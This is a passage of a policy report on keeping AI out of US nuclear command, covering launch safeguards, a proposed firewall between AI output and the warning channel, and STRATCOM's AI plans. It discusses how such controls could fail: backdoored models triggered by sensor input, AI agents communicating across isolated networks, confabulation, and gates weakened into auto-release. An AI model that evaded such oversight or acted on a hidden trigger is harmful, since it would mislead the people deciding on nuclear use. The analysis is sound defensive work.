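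A more basic problem is that only the president can order a nuclear launch, while the Coons-Reed ban applies to the defense secretary and Gillibrand's to the Department of Defense. Either ban would make it illegal for the department to operate a forbidden system, even at the president's request, but a president could still ask a commercial chatbot whether to launch and follow its advice.

Military crews could not fill this gap. They must refuse clearly illegal orders, but a launch order contains only a time, an option and some codes. A missile officer who received one could check that it was authentic, but not whether a person or a program had made the decision. To enforce a ban before launch, engineers would have to build the requirement for a human decision into the equipment that creates the order.

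## Technical barriers that require human authorisation

Engineers have been building requirements for human action into American nuclear weapons since the early 1960s. These safeguards were meant to stop accidents, thieves and disobedient officers, but most would also obstruct software that tried to launch a missile by itself. They protect the weapons and the launch order much better than they protect the information a president relies on. A firewall for AI would have to protect that information too, which is a harder engineering problem.

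### Locks, codes and second people

A permissive action link is a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for all American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which allied forces partly controlled. The earliest links were little more than combination locks. The most advanced type takes a twelve-digit code and disables the weapon after several wrong attempts.

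Not every weapon has all of these devices. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the long-range forces rely on codes that higher command sends after the president's authorisation. Missile and submarine crews cannot launch, and bomber crews cannot use their nuclear weapons, until they receive these codes. Software that took over a missile crew's console would still lack the code needed to launch.

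Warheads also contain a lock that needs a deliberate human act. A barrier shields the parts essential to a nuclear detonation from stray electricity, and a switch called a stronglink controls the way in. The switch lets power through when it receives one particular pattern of long and short pulses, and locks up if it receives any other. Modern safety rules require two independent stronglinks. One needs a pattern that signals human intent, which a person must enter because the weapon may not store it. The other lets power through only when the weapon senses the expected flight path. Before these signals arrive, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident.

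Designers can aim for such figures partly because lightning and static electricity do not produce complicated patterns of pulses. A false missile warning is harder to screen out because it can look exactly like a true one.

The two-person rule guards against a lone saboteur or a single careless technician. At least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, gives the example of the Titan II missile, whose launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both keys at once. The rule does not apply to the president's decision. Nobel laureates have proposed that it should, in a declaration quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*

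Launch orders reach crews as emergency action messages, and authentication stops crews from acting on a forged or garbled one. Minuteman missile crews compare a code in the message with one in a sealed envelope, kept in a safe with two locks so that neither officer can open it alone. Both officers must agree that the order is valid and turn their keys together, and a crew in another launch centre must do the same.

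The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) updated the general rules for these protections. The rules now require measures against unauthorised actions "by physical or digital means", and the armed services must certify software before using it in nuclear operations. They define "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without "absolute assurance" that it will not occur. The rules mainly cover weapons, delivery vehicles and supporting equipment. A separate, classified directive governs the safety and security of nuclear command and control, so outsiders know much less about the barriers around warning and planning computers.

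### Separating networks

Physical isolation, often called an air gap, means a computer has no connection to outside networks, so intruders cannot reach it remotely and it cannot send anything out. Some nuclear systems have been hard to reach partly because they were old. NC3 used floppy disks until 2019, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) predicts that the change from analog to digital equipment will bring greater speed and resilience but also "unprecedented vulnerabilities".

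Complete isolation would make an AI system useless for missile warning, which needs live data. A one-way link partly solves this problem. Typically, a light source at one end of an optical fibre transmits to a detector at the other, with no equipment for sending light back. Malicious software cannot reverse the flow because the hardware fixes its direction. But the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to repeat messages or add extra data that lets the receiver correct errors.

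A cross-domain gate is a controlled connection that passes only approved data between networks of different trust levels. It checks each part of a message against rules and rejects anything that does not fit. Stricter gates discard even an acceptable message and build a new one from the approved values, so nothing hidden in the original gets through. These techniques are established, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems includes both hardware-enforced one-way flows and human review of transfers.

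| Barrier | What it prevents | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | Arming or launch without the code | Misuse by someone who has the code |
| Two-person rule | Sabotage or error by one person | A mistake that both people make |
| Message authentication | Forged or altered orders | A genuine order based on false information |
| Physical isolation | Intrusion through a network | Anything people carry in, and faults already inside |
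| One-way link | Any signal in the reverse direction | False data in the permitted direction |
| Cross-domain gate | Data in an unapproved form | False data in an approved form |

### How a firewall for AI could work

Researchers have called for barriers around AI in nuclear operations more often than they have designed them. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes the specific recommendations so far as "tentative and scattershot". The network and its two American partners, the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, plan to develop detailed options and test them in tabletop exercises. Existing components and published suggestions are already enough to sketch a possible firewall for missile warning.

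Engineers would start by putting the AI on its own network. It would receive copies of the sensor data through a one-way link, so it could not alter the originals or send anything back towards the sensors. The original data would still go straight to the warning officers. One of the tests for lower-risk uses of AI proposed in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) is that people and systems can carry on competently if the AI fails, and this arrangement would meet it.

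Engineers could restrict the AI to sending its results in a fixed format. Suppose that each message contained a confidence rating (none, medium or high), one of 50 launch areas, a number of missiles from 0 to 2,999 and a time to impact from 1 to 60 minutes. There would be 27 million possible messages (3 × 50 × 3,000 × 60), far fewer than the number of possible paragraphs of text. The format would leave almost no room for malicious code, a persuasive argument or hidden instructions to another AI system. It would also leave no room for an explanation, but engineers could partly make up for that by adding the reference numbers of satellite and radar tracks, so that an officer could look up the data instead of reading the AI's account of them.

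Next, the gate would label the message as AI output and record the model version, the sensors used and the time. The gate should do this because a faulty model might mislabel its own output. Shanahan wants American leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support the development of nuclear options. The label would have to stay attached as the information was passed on. Otherwise the STRATCOM commander might treat a satellite report and an AI assessment as two separate pieces of evidence, when the AI had only analysed the satellite report.

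An authorised officer would then compare the message with evidence that had not passed through the AI, such as the direct satellite feed. Without this step, as Lin points out, a leader could technically be in the loop but have only the AI's output to judge by. A second officer could repeat the comparison, in keeping with the two-person rule. The Pentagon bars anyone with access to certain secrets about bypassing weapon safeguards from serving on a two-person team that could reach a weapon. By the same logic, an engineer who knew how to defeat the gate should not be one of its reviewers.

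Finally, the officer would release the message with a digital signature, a number that a computer calculates from a secret key and the exact contents of the message. The key would be stored on a physical card that never connected to the AI network. Computers in the warning channel would reject any message that lacked a valid signature or had changed since the officer signed it. Each signature would apply to one numbered message and expire within minutes, so an officer could not approve a series of warnings in advance, in the way that the Soviet General Staff would have approved a launch by activating Perimeter.

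Some of this resembles the way engineers protect warheads. They isolate the critical parts, use a signal that an accident is unlikely to produce and install two independent locks. They also include a "weaklink", a component that fails early in a fire or crash and leaves the weapon safely unable to detonate. The weaklink idea does not transfer well to missile warning, because a broken gate might conceal a real attack if officers could receive warnings only through the AI. Officers would need to be able to assess and report an attack from the direct feeds with the AI switched off.

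### Tracing a false warning

Suppose sunlight reflects off clouds near a Russian missile field, as it did over the United States in 1983, and one American infrared satellite detects five bright spots. The AI's training data included few reflections of this kind.

The satellite data reach the warning team's display and the AI by separate routes. Within seconds the AI reports high confidence that five missiles are on their way, with 29 minutes to impact. The gate checks that every value is within the permitted range and adds its label. It then passes the message to a reviewing officer, and nobody outside the warning team can see it yet.

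The officer looks up the five tracks in the direct feed and finds the bright spots there too, so the AI has not invented them. But a second satellite viewing the same area from another angle shows nothing, and the spots are not moving as rising missiles would. A second officer checks both feeds and agrees. They refuse to release the AI's message, and by minute four of Blair's timetable the team reports no confidence in the attack. They could not have waited for ground radar, which would detect missiles from Russia at minute ten at the earliest.

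If the AI had also recommended a retaliatory strike, the gate would have blocked the recommendation because the format has no field for it. An intruder who controlled the AI network could not have sent the false rating directly to the president's advisers, because the network would have no connection to them and the intruder would lack an officer's key.

The firewall would be much less useful if the second satellite were out of service, because the officers would then have only the picture that had misled the AI. They might report medium confidence, and officials would then alert the president even though every component of the firewall had worked correctly.

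The comparison could fail completely if realistic test data entered at the sensors, before the two routes divided. In November 1979 the simulation entered later, at NORAD's computer, so the direct feeds contradicted it. A more complete simulation could have fooled both the AI and the officers checking it. As Lin notes, someone would have to look beyond the sensor data to reject such a simulation.

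### Before the launch channel or before the warning channel

Governments could place this barrier at two points. A barrier before the launch channel would keep AI output away from the equipment that composes, authenticates and sends launch orders. A barrier before the warning and advice channels would keep AI output from the president's advisers until someone had checked it. The trace above used the second barrier. The first would have made no difference, because officers can pass a false confidence rating to the president by telephone, without any electronic connection to the launch equipment, and the president can then give a properly authenticated order.

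Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, supports a barrier before the launch channel, with AI used in early warning remaining "physically disconnected from nuclear launch authority". The president holds that authority and has to receive warnings, so Kimball presumably means that no electronic path should lead from the AI to the launch equipment. McGuire's position, as he explained it to ChinaTalk, would also fit a barrier at this point but no earlier, because he wants to use AI widely in NC3 while leaving the first decision on nuclear use to a person.

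A launch-channel barrier would be fairly easy to build. People already give, authenticate and carry out the order, so engineers would mostly be preserving the current arrangement. The military would also lose little, since AI could save at most a few minutes in formatting and sending a short message. The main exception is routing messages through a damaged network. AI could still help there if it handled only sealed messages that it could neither create nor alter, although it might fail to deliver one.

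Support for an earlier barrier is less direct. Shanahan wants leaders to know what part AI played in the intelligence and recommendations they receive, and he accepts that some uses may need guardrails or outright bans, but he does not propose a gate. Lin's tests for lower-risk uses also support a check at this stage, since they include enough time for people to review the output and a clear factual standard for judging it. The policy options in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable report include a special testing regime for AI in nuclear-related systems, with attention to air-gapped deployments and to how well people and AI perform together. None of the options specifies where in the warning process a barrier should go.

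Kimball would go further than requiring human authorisation. He opposes any use of AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans, or to choose new ones after a nuclear war has begun. Lin is more willing to accept AI in advance planning, because people have time to examine a proposed target before anyone acts on it, but considers target selection during a conflict riskier. Lin's distinction seems right. Planners could spend weeks comparing an AI-generated target list with other intelligence, so requiring human authorisation would delay them very little. During an attack, the same comparison might use up most of the time available.

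Governments have good reason to adopt a launch-channel barrier even if they cannot agree on anything more, because it prevents the worst failure with little downside. The earlier barrier addresses the more likely failure, in which a person orders a launch because of bad information. It is worth building only if officers keep a source of evidence that the AI has not processed, because otherwise they could not check the result they were signing for.

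### What a gate cannot tell

A gate can check that a message has the right format and that an authorised person released it, but not that the message is true. In June 1980, a faulty chip put twos in a field meant for the number of missiles. Two is a valid digit, so a gate that checked only the format would have let the false warning through. NORAD later fixed this by comparing outgoing messages with the original data. A gate can do this for a copied number, but not for a judgement about whether a bright spot is a missile.

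An officer quoted in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* argued that a human must be in the loop because there is no way to tell whether an AI system's output is sound if its input data were corrupted. This argument works only if the human has other evidence, since a person can't detect the corruption from the output alone. Some of that other evidence may also contain AI output that arrived through shared intelligence.

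Isolation does not remove faults that are already in a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that poisoned training data or tampered code can give a model a hidden backdoor that makes it misbehave on a particular input. A model trained elsewhere would carry the backdoor onto the isolated network. The attacker could then activate it without a connection if a sensor could pick up the trigger, such as an unusual pattern of heat. The memo also describes confabulation, in which generative AI confidently presents false information. Restricting output to a fixed format would shorten a false answer but not make it more accurate.

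Networks are also not always as isolated as their operators believe. AI agents running on supposedly separate machines might find a way to communicate with one another. In 1979, NORAD's test data reached its live displays by a route that nobody could identify. Engineers also have to install new software on isolated systems, and each time they could bring in something harmful. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges whose control systems had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive.

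### Time and upkeep

The more thoroughly officers check an AI's analysis, the less time it saves. Suppose that the AI can do in ten seconds an analysis that takes officers three minutes. If they can check its answer in ninety seconds, they finish eighty seconds sooner. If a proper check requires them to repeat the whole analysis, they save no time. The AI may still be useful as a second opinion, but it would not give the president more time to think. How well officers judge its output under time pressure matters as much as how long they take.

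Some delay may be desirable. A panellist at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable said that slow responses can help calm a nuclear crisis, partly because communication between people gives governments time and imposes restraint. This argument supports slowing a decision to launch more than it supports slowing the first report of an attack. A president who hears about a possible attack a minute later has a minute less to investigate it, unless the United States gives up the option of launching before the warheads land.

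The gate would also need constant maintenance. A new kind of missile might not fit the old message format, and a new version of the AI might use its confidence ratings differently. In either case, engineers would have to change the rules, test them and have the software certified again. Mishra and Reiner write that security planners have historically preferred nuclear systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. A gate can meet this standard even if the AI behind it does not, but only if its rules are simple. Each exception engineers add for a useful new kind of output makes the gate harder to test.

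The roundtable report also recommends preventing "function creep", in which AI approved for a low-risk task gradually takes on more sensitive ones. A gate could slow this down, since engineers would have to change the permitted format before the AI could send anything new. But people who find a barrier inconvenient may weaken it. Blair said that the Strategic Air Command set the Minuteman launch codes to eight zeros because it worried that crews might not have the codes when they needed them. He said the launch checklist told crews to confirm this setting until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile. If Blair was right, the lock worked as designed but would not have stopped anyone who had seen the checklist. Officers who had approved hundreds of accurate AI assessments might similarly ask for a setting that released the next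 one automatically.

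## United States plans for AI in nuclear command, tested against both approaches

American commanders publicly rule out AI that decides to launch nuclear weapons, but they want AI for much of the work around that decision. The uses they request range from predicting which missile parts will fail to drafting strike options for the president. A ban limited to the launch decision would permit nearly all of these uses. A firewall would permit most of them only after a person checked the output, which would take up some of the time that officers hope AI will save.

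### What the commanders have said

General Anthony Cotton, who then led STRATCOM, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee the fullest official statement of US plans in March 2025. He wrote that STRATCOM "will use AI/ML [machine learning] to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He repeated the Nuclear Posture Review's promise to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. He also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which implies that STRATCOM had not yet done this but meant to. Shanahan later judged that no nuclear-armed state seemed to intend direct integration, which is compatible with Cotton's statement only if "direct" excludes software that supports decisions.

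Cotton was more specific in speeches in late 2024, which The War Zone quotes. He said that if the president asked him for a new option, he would rather reply in a couple of minutes than a couple of hours. He also wanted AI to speed up work on intelligence and on the status of his own forces. He promised that STRATCOM would never have anything like the WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

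He also acknowledged risks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, he called for research into both unexpected behaviour by AI models and "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". An AI summary of intelligence that reached the president would be an example of indirect integration.

Admiral Richard Correll took over from Cotton in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). His written answers before his confirmation hearing, *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, do not mention AI in the part on NC3, though he promised to explore "all possible technologies" to keep the network reliable. Salem, in *STRATCOM*, reports that at STRATCOM's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, Correll listed AI and autonomous systems among the things the Pentagon was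 integrating while it modernised its nuclear forces. That remark does not establish whether any of the AI is in NC3.

AI in nuclear operations does not seem to be a priority for the Pentagon as a whole. The defence analysts Scharre and Depp judge in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that it is "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

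The officers' assurances about human control also differ in scope. At a 2025 symposium that The War Zone covered, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the Air Force said that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. His assurance covers only that decision, while Cotton's also covers the information the president receives. The War Zone summarised the officials' position as keeping humans "in or at least on the loop". A person on the loop can stop a system but need not approve its actions, so this standard is weaker than the one Cotton gave the Senate in the same month.

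### Uses in service, in testing and only proposed

Maintenance is probably the most advanced use. BigDATAwire's *Air Force Looks to AI to Help Maintain Bombers, ICBMs* (2022) reported that Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers and land-based missiles, would use AI from the company Virtualitics to make both more reliable. Virtualitics has since announced a contract to predict maintenance needs for the Minuteman III missile. The announcement is good evidence of the Air Force's purchase, but not of how well the software works.

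In July 2026 the Air Force asked industry for information about an AI agent that could bring together roughly 60 sources of data on the Minuteman III, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026). TechRadar's *US Air Force wants AI help to keep its Minuteman III nukes* adds that the sources range from local hard drives to shared networks, and that the agent would give staff a single interface for design drawings, maintenance records and other material. The agent is still only a proposal, since a request for information comes before any contract. It would also create a security risk, because an intruder who now has to break into many separate systems might need to break into only one.

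AI for cyber defence is somewhere between testing and service. Cotton described a pilot project to monitor NC3 networks for intrusions, and planned to add AI to such defences. A year later, Davis (2026), the head of Global Strike Command, wrote in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* that the command was using machine learning to detect and defend against intrusions. He presented this as part of a continuing transformation, so it is unclear how many systems the software protects. Scharre and Depp also cite NC3 cybersecurity as an area of progress.

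Software already combines sensor data for missile warning, but officials do not describe it as AI. The Senate committee mentioned a Space Command system that combines data from ground and space sensors in a question to Correll. Correll also wants to give warning centres data from "non-traditional" sensors, meaning those outside the established warning system.

Cotton said in October 2024 that STRATCOM was working on "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools", but he did not say that anyone was using them. Davis describes a new planning system that merges several older ones into a single real-time tool. He does not call it AI, though software that drafted strike options would presumably need something like AI.

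Using AI to route messages is only an idea so far. Major General Ty Neuman, who directs planning at Global Strike Command, told the 2025 symposium that AI should find "the fastest and most secure pathway" for an order from the president to the forces. He said a human operator could not tell which of many signal paths an enemy had compromised. He did not suggest that AI should write or authorise the order. On the same panel, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force proposed using AI to predict faults in NC3 equipment, plan upgrades and spot trends in cyberattacks.

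Poor data and staff shortages have probably slowed these plans more than any law. Breaking Defense quotes Cotton saying that STRATCOM had "a long way to go" in centralising its data, partly because the formats differed. He told the Senate that he also needed data scientists who could work at several levels of classification. Peter Hays, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, adds that too many organisations share responsibility for NC3, even though the STRATCOM commander formally leads it.

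### Why officers want AI

The first pressure to adopt AI comes from ageing equipment. Davis writes that the president relies on NC3 systems with a Cold War design and that there is "no remaining margin" in the older forces. The Minuteman III has been on alert for 55 years, and Global Strike Command is tracking 410 ways in which ageing parts could affect its availability. This is a good reason to use AI to predict failures, but a weaker reason to use it in warning or planning, since the military could replace an old computer with a new one that ran simple, predictable software.

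Modernisation does affect the timing of the choice, however. Cotton said that STRATCOM had published three requirements documents for the next generation of NC3 in the previous year and expected to publish six more in the 2025 budget year. If officials want a gate between AI and the warning channel, documents like these are the place to require it. Contractors have little reason to build a gate that isn't required, and adding one to finished equipment would probably cost more.

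Officers also have more data than they can examine. Cotton said AI would let STRATCOM keep terabytes of data that "would otherwise hit the floor", and Correll's extra sensors would produce even more. This is a stronger argument for using AI in warning, because officers cannot use a sensor reading to recognize a false alarm if nobody looks at it.

Finally, new weapons may leave less time to respond. Davis points to China's DF-5C missile, unveiled in September 2025, which might be able to place a warhead in partial orbit and attack from an unexpected direction. Radars facing the usual routes might then detect it late or not at all. Hays adds Russia's hypersonic weapons. He also cites the anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China are developing, which could blind the satellites that give the earliest warning.

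Officers conclude from these pressures that AI could give leaders more time, or in Cotton's phrase expand "Presidential decision space". But his example, preparing options in minutes instead of hours, would not help much in a surprise attack. With missiles due to land in thirty minutes, planners would not draft a new plan, and the president would most likely pick a prepared option from the black book. Faster drafting would matter more in a slower crisis. For instance, Russia might use one nuclear weapon in a war in Europe, and the president might ask for a limited response that no existing plan provided.

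In a crisis like that, the planners could use the time they saved for checking. Suppose the president allows two hours, and planners currently need 100 minutes to draft an option and 20 to check it. If AI produced the draft in five minutes, they would have 115 minutes to look for mistakes. If the president instead came to expect an answer within a couple of minutes, which is closer to Cotton's example, the planners would have less time to check than they do today.

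### Six uses under four rules

The table applies four rules to six uses of AI. The first rule is the 2022 wording shared by the United States, France and the United Kingdom. In the table, its phrase "control and involvement" means that a human must sign off, because the United States has promised a human in the loop for the same actions. France and the United Kingdom could argue that human supervision is enough.

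The second rule forbids AI from making the launch decision, as the Senate committee's draft does on its narrower and more likely reading. The third also forbids AI from selecting targets. The fourth is a firewall around the warning, planning and launch channels. An asterisk marks a cell that lawyers or engineers could reasonably dispute.

| Use of AI | 2022 wording | Ban on launch decisions | Ban that includes targeting | Firewall |
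|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting maintenance | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits* |
| Routing messages | Permits with sign-off* | Permits | Permits* | Permits with sign-off* |
| Fusing sensor data for warning | Permits with sign-off | Permits | Permits | Permits with sign-off |
| Summarising intelligence | Permits with sign-off* | Permits | Permits* | Permits with sign-off* |
| Generating strike options | Permits with sign-off* | Permits | Forbids* | Permits with sign-off |
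| Transmitting a launch order | Permits with sign-off | Permits | Permits* | Permits with sign-off* |

**Maintenance.** A firewall would not affect predictions that go only to repair crews. But Cotton also wanted AI to help him understand the status of his forces. Suppose the software predicted that 30 of the 400 Minuteman missiles would probably fail, and planners therefore assigned a second missile to some targets. The prediction would have influenced a strike plan, so a person should check such predictions before they reach planners.

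**Message routing.** Delivering an order is clearly part of "executing" a decision, but how closely people must control the delivery is debatable. A government could say that it keeps control if people authorise the order and set the routing rules in advance. A stricter reading would require someone to approve each path. A targeting ban would not normally apply, but Senator Gillibrand's bill would also stop AI from executing a launch, and a lawyer could argue that this includes carrying the order. If the messages were sealed, they would not need sign-off at the firewall. If engineers also sent copies by fixed routes, a bad choice by the AI would delay one copy without losing the order.

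**Intelligence summaries.** The 2022 wording covers only actions critical to informing the president. A summary read aloud on the emergency conference call would surely qualify, but a monthly report on construction at a missile base might not. A targeting ban is just as hard to apply, because a summary that listed a rival's mobile launchers in order of importance would be very close to a target list. A firewall could stop the summary only if the gate identified it as AI output. If the label had been lost at another agency, the gate would treat the summary as ordinary intelligence.

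**Strike options.** A ban that includes targeting would forbid software that chose what to hit. It might still allow software that matched weapons and timings to targets people had already chosen, which could preserve much of the speed Cotton wanted. Under the 2022 wording, a government might treat routine revisions of old plans as too remote from any decision to be critical, but it could hardly treat an option the president had just requested that way.

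**Launch orders.** None of these officers proposed having AI compose the launch order. A ban on AI launch decisions would allow AI to compose it, while Gillibrand's bill would forbid that. A firewall could let AI format an order for an officer to check. The physical separation that Kimball wants would rule this out, but would add little delay.

### What each rule would cost the military

A ban limited to the launch decision would permit all six uses. It would hardly constrain commanders who already say the president will always decide, though it would bind any successors who disagreed. It would not make the uses the military is planning any safer.

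Adding targeting to the ban would block one of the six uses, but it is the one Cotton described most enthusiastically. The ban would still allow AI whose output could mislead the president about whether an attack was under way.

A firewall need not forbid any of the six, but it would slow the ones that officers value for speed, message routing most of all. If a damaged network forced the AI to choose a new path five times and an officer took 20 seconds to approve each choice, approval alone would take 100 seconds of the roughly two minutes that Blair's timetable allows for formatting and sending the order. Neuman wants AI for this task because people cannot judge which path is safe, so the officer's approval would add little. Sealed messages and fixed backup routes would protect the order better.

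Sensor fusion raises a different problem, because the picture changes constantly. If it updated every ten seconds and an officer needed thirty seconds to check each update, the three minutes before the first confidence report would bring 18 updates and require nine minutes of checking. Officers could instead sign only the confidence rating and let the picture update without approval. That would be much faster, but a convincing picture might persuade them before they had checked anything. Correll's additional sensors would increase this risk unless officers could still see a few original feeds on a separate screen.

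Sign-off on intelligence summaries would catch invented information much more easily than omissions. A reviewer could check a summary's references and discover that a missile movement in the summary was made up. The reviewer could not easily discover what the AI had left out, because it was used to summarize data that nobody had time to read in full.

The harm from delaying strike options would depend on how long the president was willing to wait. In a crisis, a proper check would rule out Cotton's two-minute answer, but an answer in half an hour would still be much faster than the couple of hours he wanted to avoid.

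Cyber defence is missing from the table, but it may be the hardest use to fit behind a firewall. Software that cuts suspicious connections by itself works much faster than software that only alerts staff to an intrusion, but it could disconnect a working radar during an attack. Neither ban would apply, because the software doesn't decide on a launch or select targets. Requiring approval for every disconnection would give an intruder more time. Engineers could instead let the software act alone on office and maintenance networks, but require a person's approval before it disconnects a warning sensor or a link to the nuclear forces.

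## Sensors, intelligence and targeting systems shared with conventional forces

Engineers can apply stricter rules to nuclear networks only if they know which networks are nuclear. In the United States this is often unclear. Saltini and colleagues quote a 2015 GAO finding that some NC3 systems serve only the nuclear mission but most also support conventional missions. This dual-use infrastructure includes satellites, radars, data links and software. AI that the military installs for a conventional purpose could therefore influence a nuclear decision even if nobody put AI into nuclear command.

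### Where nuclear command ends

The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and official descriptions of NC3 leave out a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors that feed into it or could. For example, a drone that photographs a Russian airfield for a conventional air campaign is not part of NC3, but its pictures could reach the president within minutes if they showed crews loading nuclear bombs.

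A ban on AI in NC3 would therefore not cover the drone. Extending the ban to everything that informs a nuclear decision would also bring in most of the intelligence agencies.

Countries were already placing nuclear and conventional systems together during the Cold War, as a 2021 paper from the research firm NSI notes. Analysts call this overlap entanglement. A 2017 volume from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, uses the term for missiles and aircraft that can carry either kind of warhead, for nuclear and conventional forces that share bases and support, and for conventional threats to nuclear weapons and their command systems.

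Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, explains how a conventional war could become nuclear through shared command systems. Suppose China disables an American early-warning satellite so that its conventional missiles can get past American defences. The United States might mistake this for preparation for a nuclear attack, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". American leaders might also fear losing the means to limit the damage from a nuclear war and act while they still could, which Acton calls the "damage-limitation window". Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, also stresses that an attack on a shared system weakens nuclear command even if the attacker cares only about the conventional war.

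Acton's theory is about weapons, not AI, but it shows when an AI error could do the most harm. If a satellite stopped transmitting during a war, software might attribute this to a Chinese attack when a solar storm was the cause. Officers would then be responding to an attack that had not happened, with one fewer satellite to check the software's conclusion.

Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, considers AI in systems next to nuclear command "all but certain" and warns that leaders may not know it is shaping what they see. He argues that the most consequential risks may come from AI "changing the information environment" rather than from giving it authority over weapons. He also warns of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than automation bias. The phrase suggests that officers could come to rely on AI for the facts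 they need to judge its output.

### Early-warning satellites and missile defence

An infrared satellite can detect the heat of a large rocket whether it carries a nuclear warhead towards Chicago or a conventional one towards an American base in Japan. Nuclear warning teams and missile-defence crews therefore both want its data, but the warning teams have to be much surer of what it shows. A crew defending a base may reasonably fire at a doubtful target, because a missed missile could kill hundreds of people, while a mistaken shot wastes one interceptor.

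In 2024, Agahi reports, Northrop Grumman was writing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, asked for a more ambitious system, the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the system would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and display results within five seconds. It would also attach a confidence score to each alert and pass alerts directly to other machines.

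Suppose the United States and China are fighting a conventional war and a base on Guam uses software of this kind. The base commander has set it to flag anything with at least a 20% chance of being a missile, so an object that only just qualifies is four times as likely to be harmless as to be a missile. The software misidentifies hot debris as a long-range missile still climbing towards North America and gives it a score of 25%.

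The crew on Guam ignores the track because it is heading away from the base. A machine copies the track to a picture that several headquarters share. The shared format has fields for position, speed and predicted impact, but not for the score or the name of the software. A NORAD officer sees a satellite track heading for California. The label "satellite track" is accurate, since a satellite did detect something, but it doesn't show that a program guessed what the object was.

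The officer could still check the direct satellite feed, as officers did in 1979, but with dozens of real launches under way, the debris would be harder to dismiss than the 1979 display of missiles that no sensor had detected. A gate between the warning centre's own AI and its officers would not help, because the track would come from another network as ordinary sensor data.

Peck describes the new software as a missile-defence tool, so its use in nuclear warning is possible but not a stated plan. However, Agahi cites the same project as an example of what AI could do for early warning, and machine-to-machine alerts would make the software easy to connect to nuclear warning systems.

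### JADC2 and reports that travel

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's concept for linking the sensors of all the military services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022). The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All Domain Command and Control Strategy* divides the work into three functions, "sense", "make sense" and "act". One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control (NC2) and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) with JADC2.

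Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe AI as central to "make sense", where software organises and analyses incoming information with increasing autonomy. The strategy would therefore connect nuclear command to a network in which AI interprets much of the information. "Integrate" could mean anything from a one-way feed of conventional reports to shared software on both sides. It is unclear how far the work has gone. Fujimoto and Benz note that GAO recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon develop a framework for measuring progress on the version of JADC2 that includes allies, which suggests the Pentagon lacked an adequate one.

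A false report could spread widely through such a network. In a conventional war between Russia and NATO, for example, an American army headquarters might use a language model to summarise thousands of reports a day. The model might misread an account of a Russian exercise and write that a missile brigade has collected nuclear warheads from storage. A tired intelligence officer could copy the sentence into the evening report. An air force headquarters and an ally that receives the American report could then repeat the claim.

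By morning STRATCOM has three reports from three headquarters in two countries, all based on one sentence that a model got wrong. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. It can happen without AI, but here STRATCOM could not find the cause by asking who had seen the warheads. It could do so only if each headquarters had recorded where the sentence came from, and an American labelling rule would not bind the ally.

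The strategy's emphasis on speed makes such checks less likely. It aims to let American forces "act inside an adversary's decision cycle", meaning faster than the adversary can respond. This is sensible in a tank battle, but in this example the most useful thing STRATCOM could do is spend an hour tracing the report.

### Project Maven and the target database

Project Maven is the usual name for a Pentagon team, established in 2017, that brought AI into the analysis of military imagery. CNAS's *AI, Trust, and the Future of Warfare* (2026) identifies Shanahan as its founding director, so he helped introduce the technology he warns about. His 2025 article lists Maven's computer vision models, which look for objects in images, among the applications that seem unrelated to nuclear weapons but could affect decisions about them.

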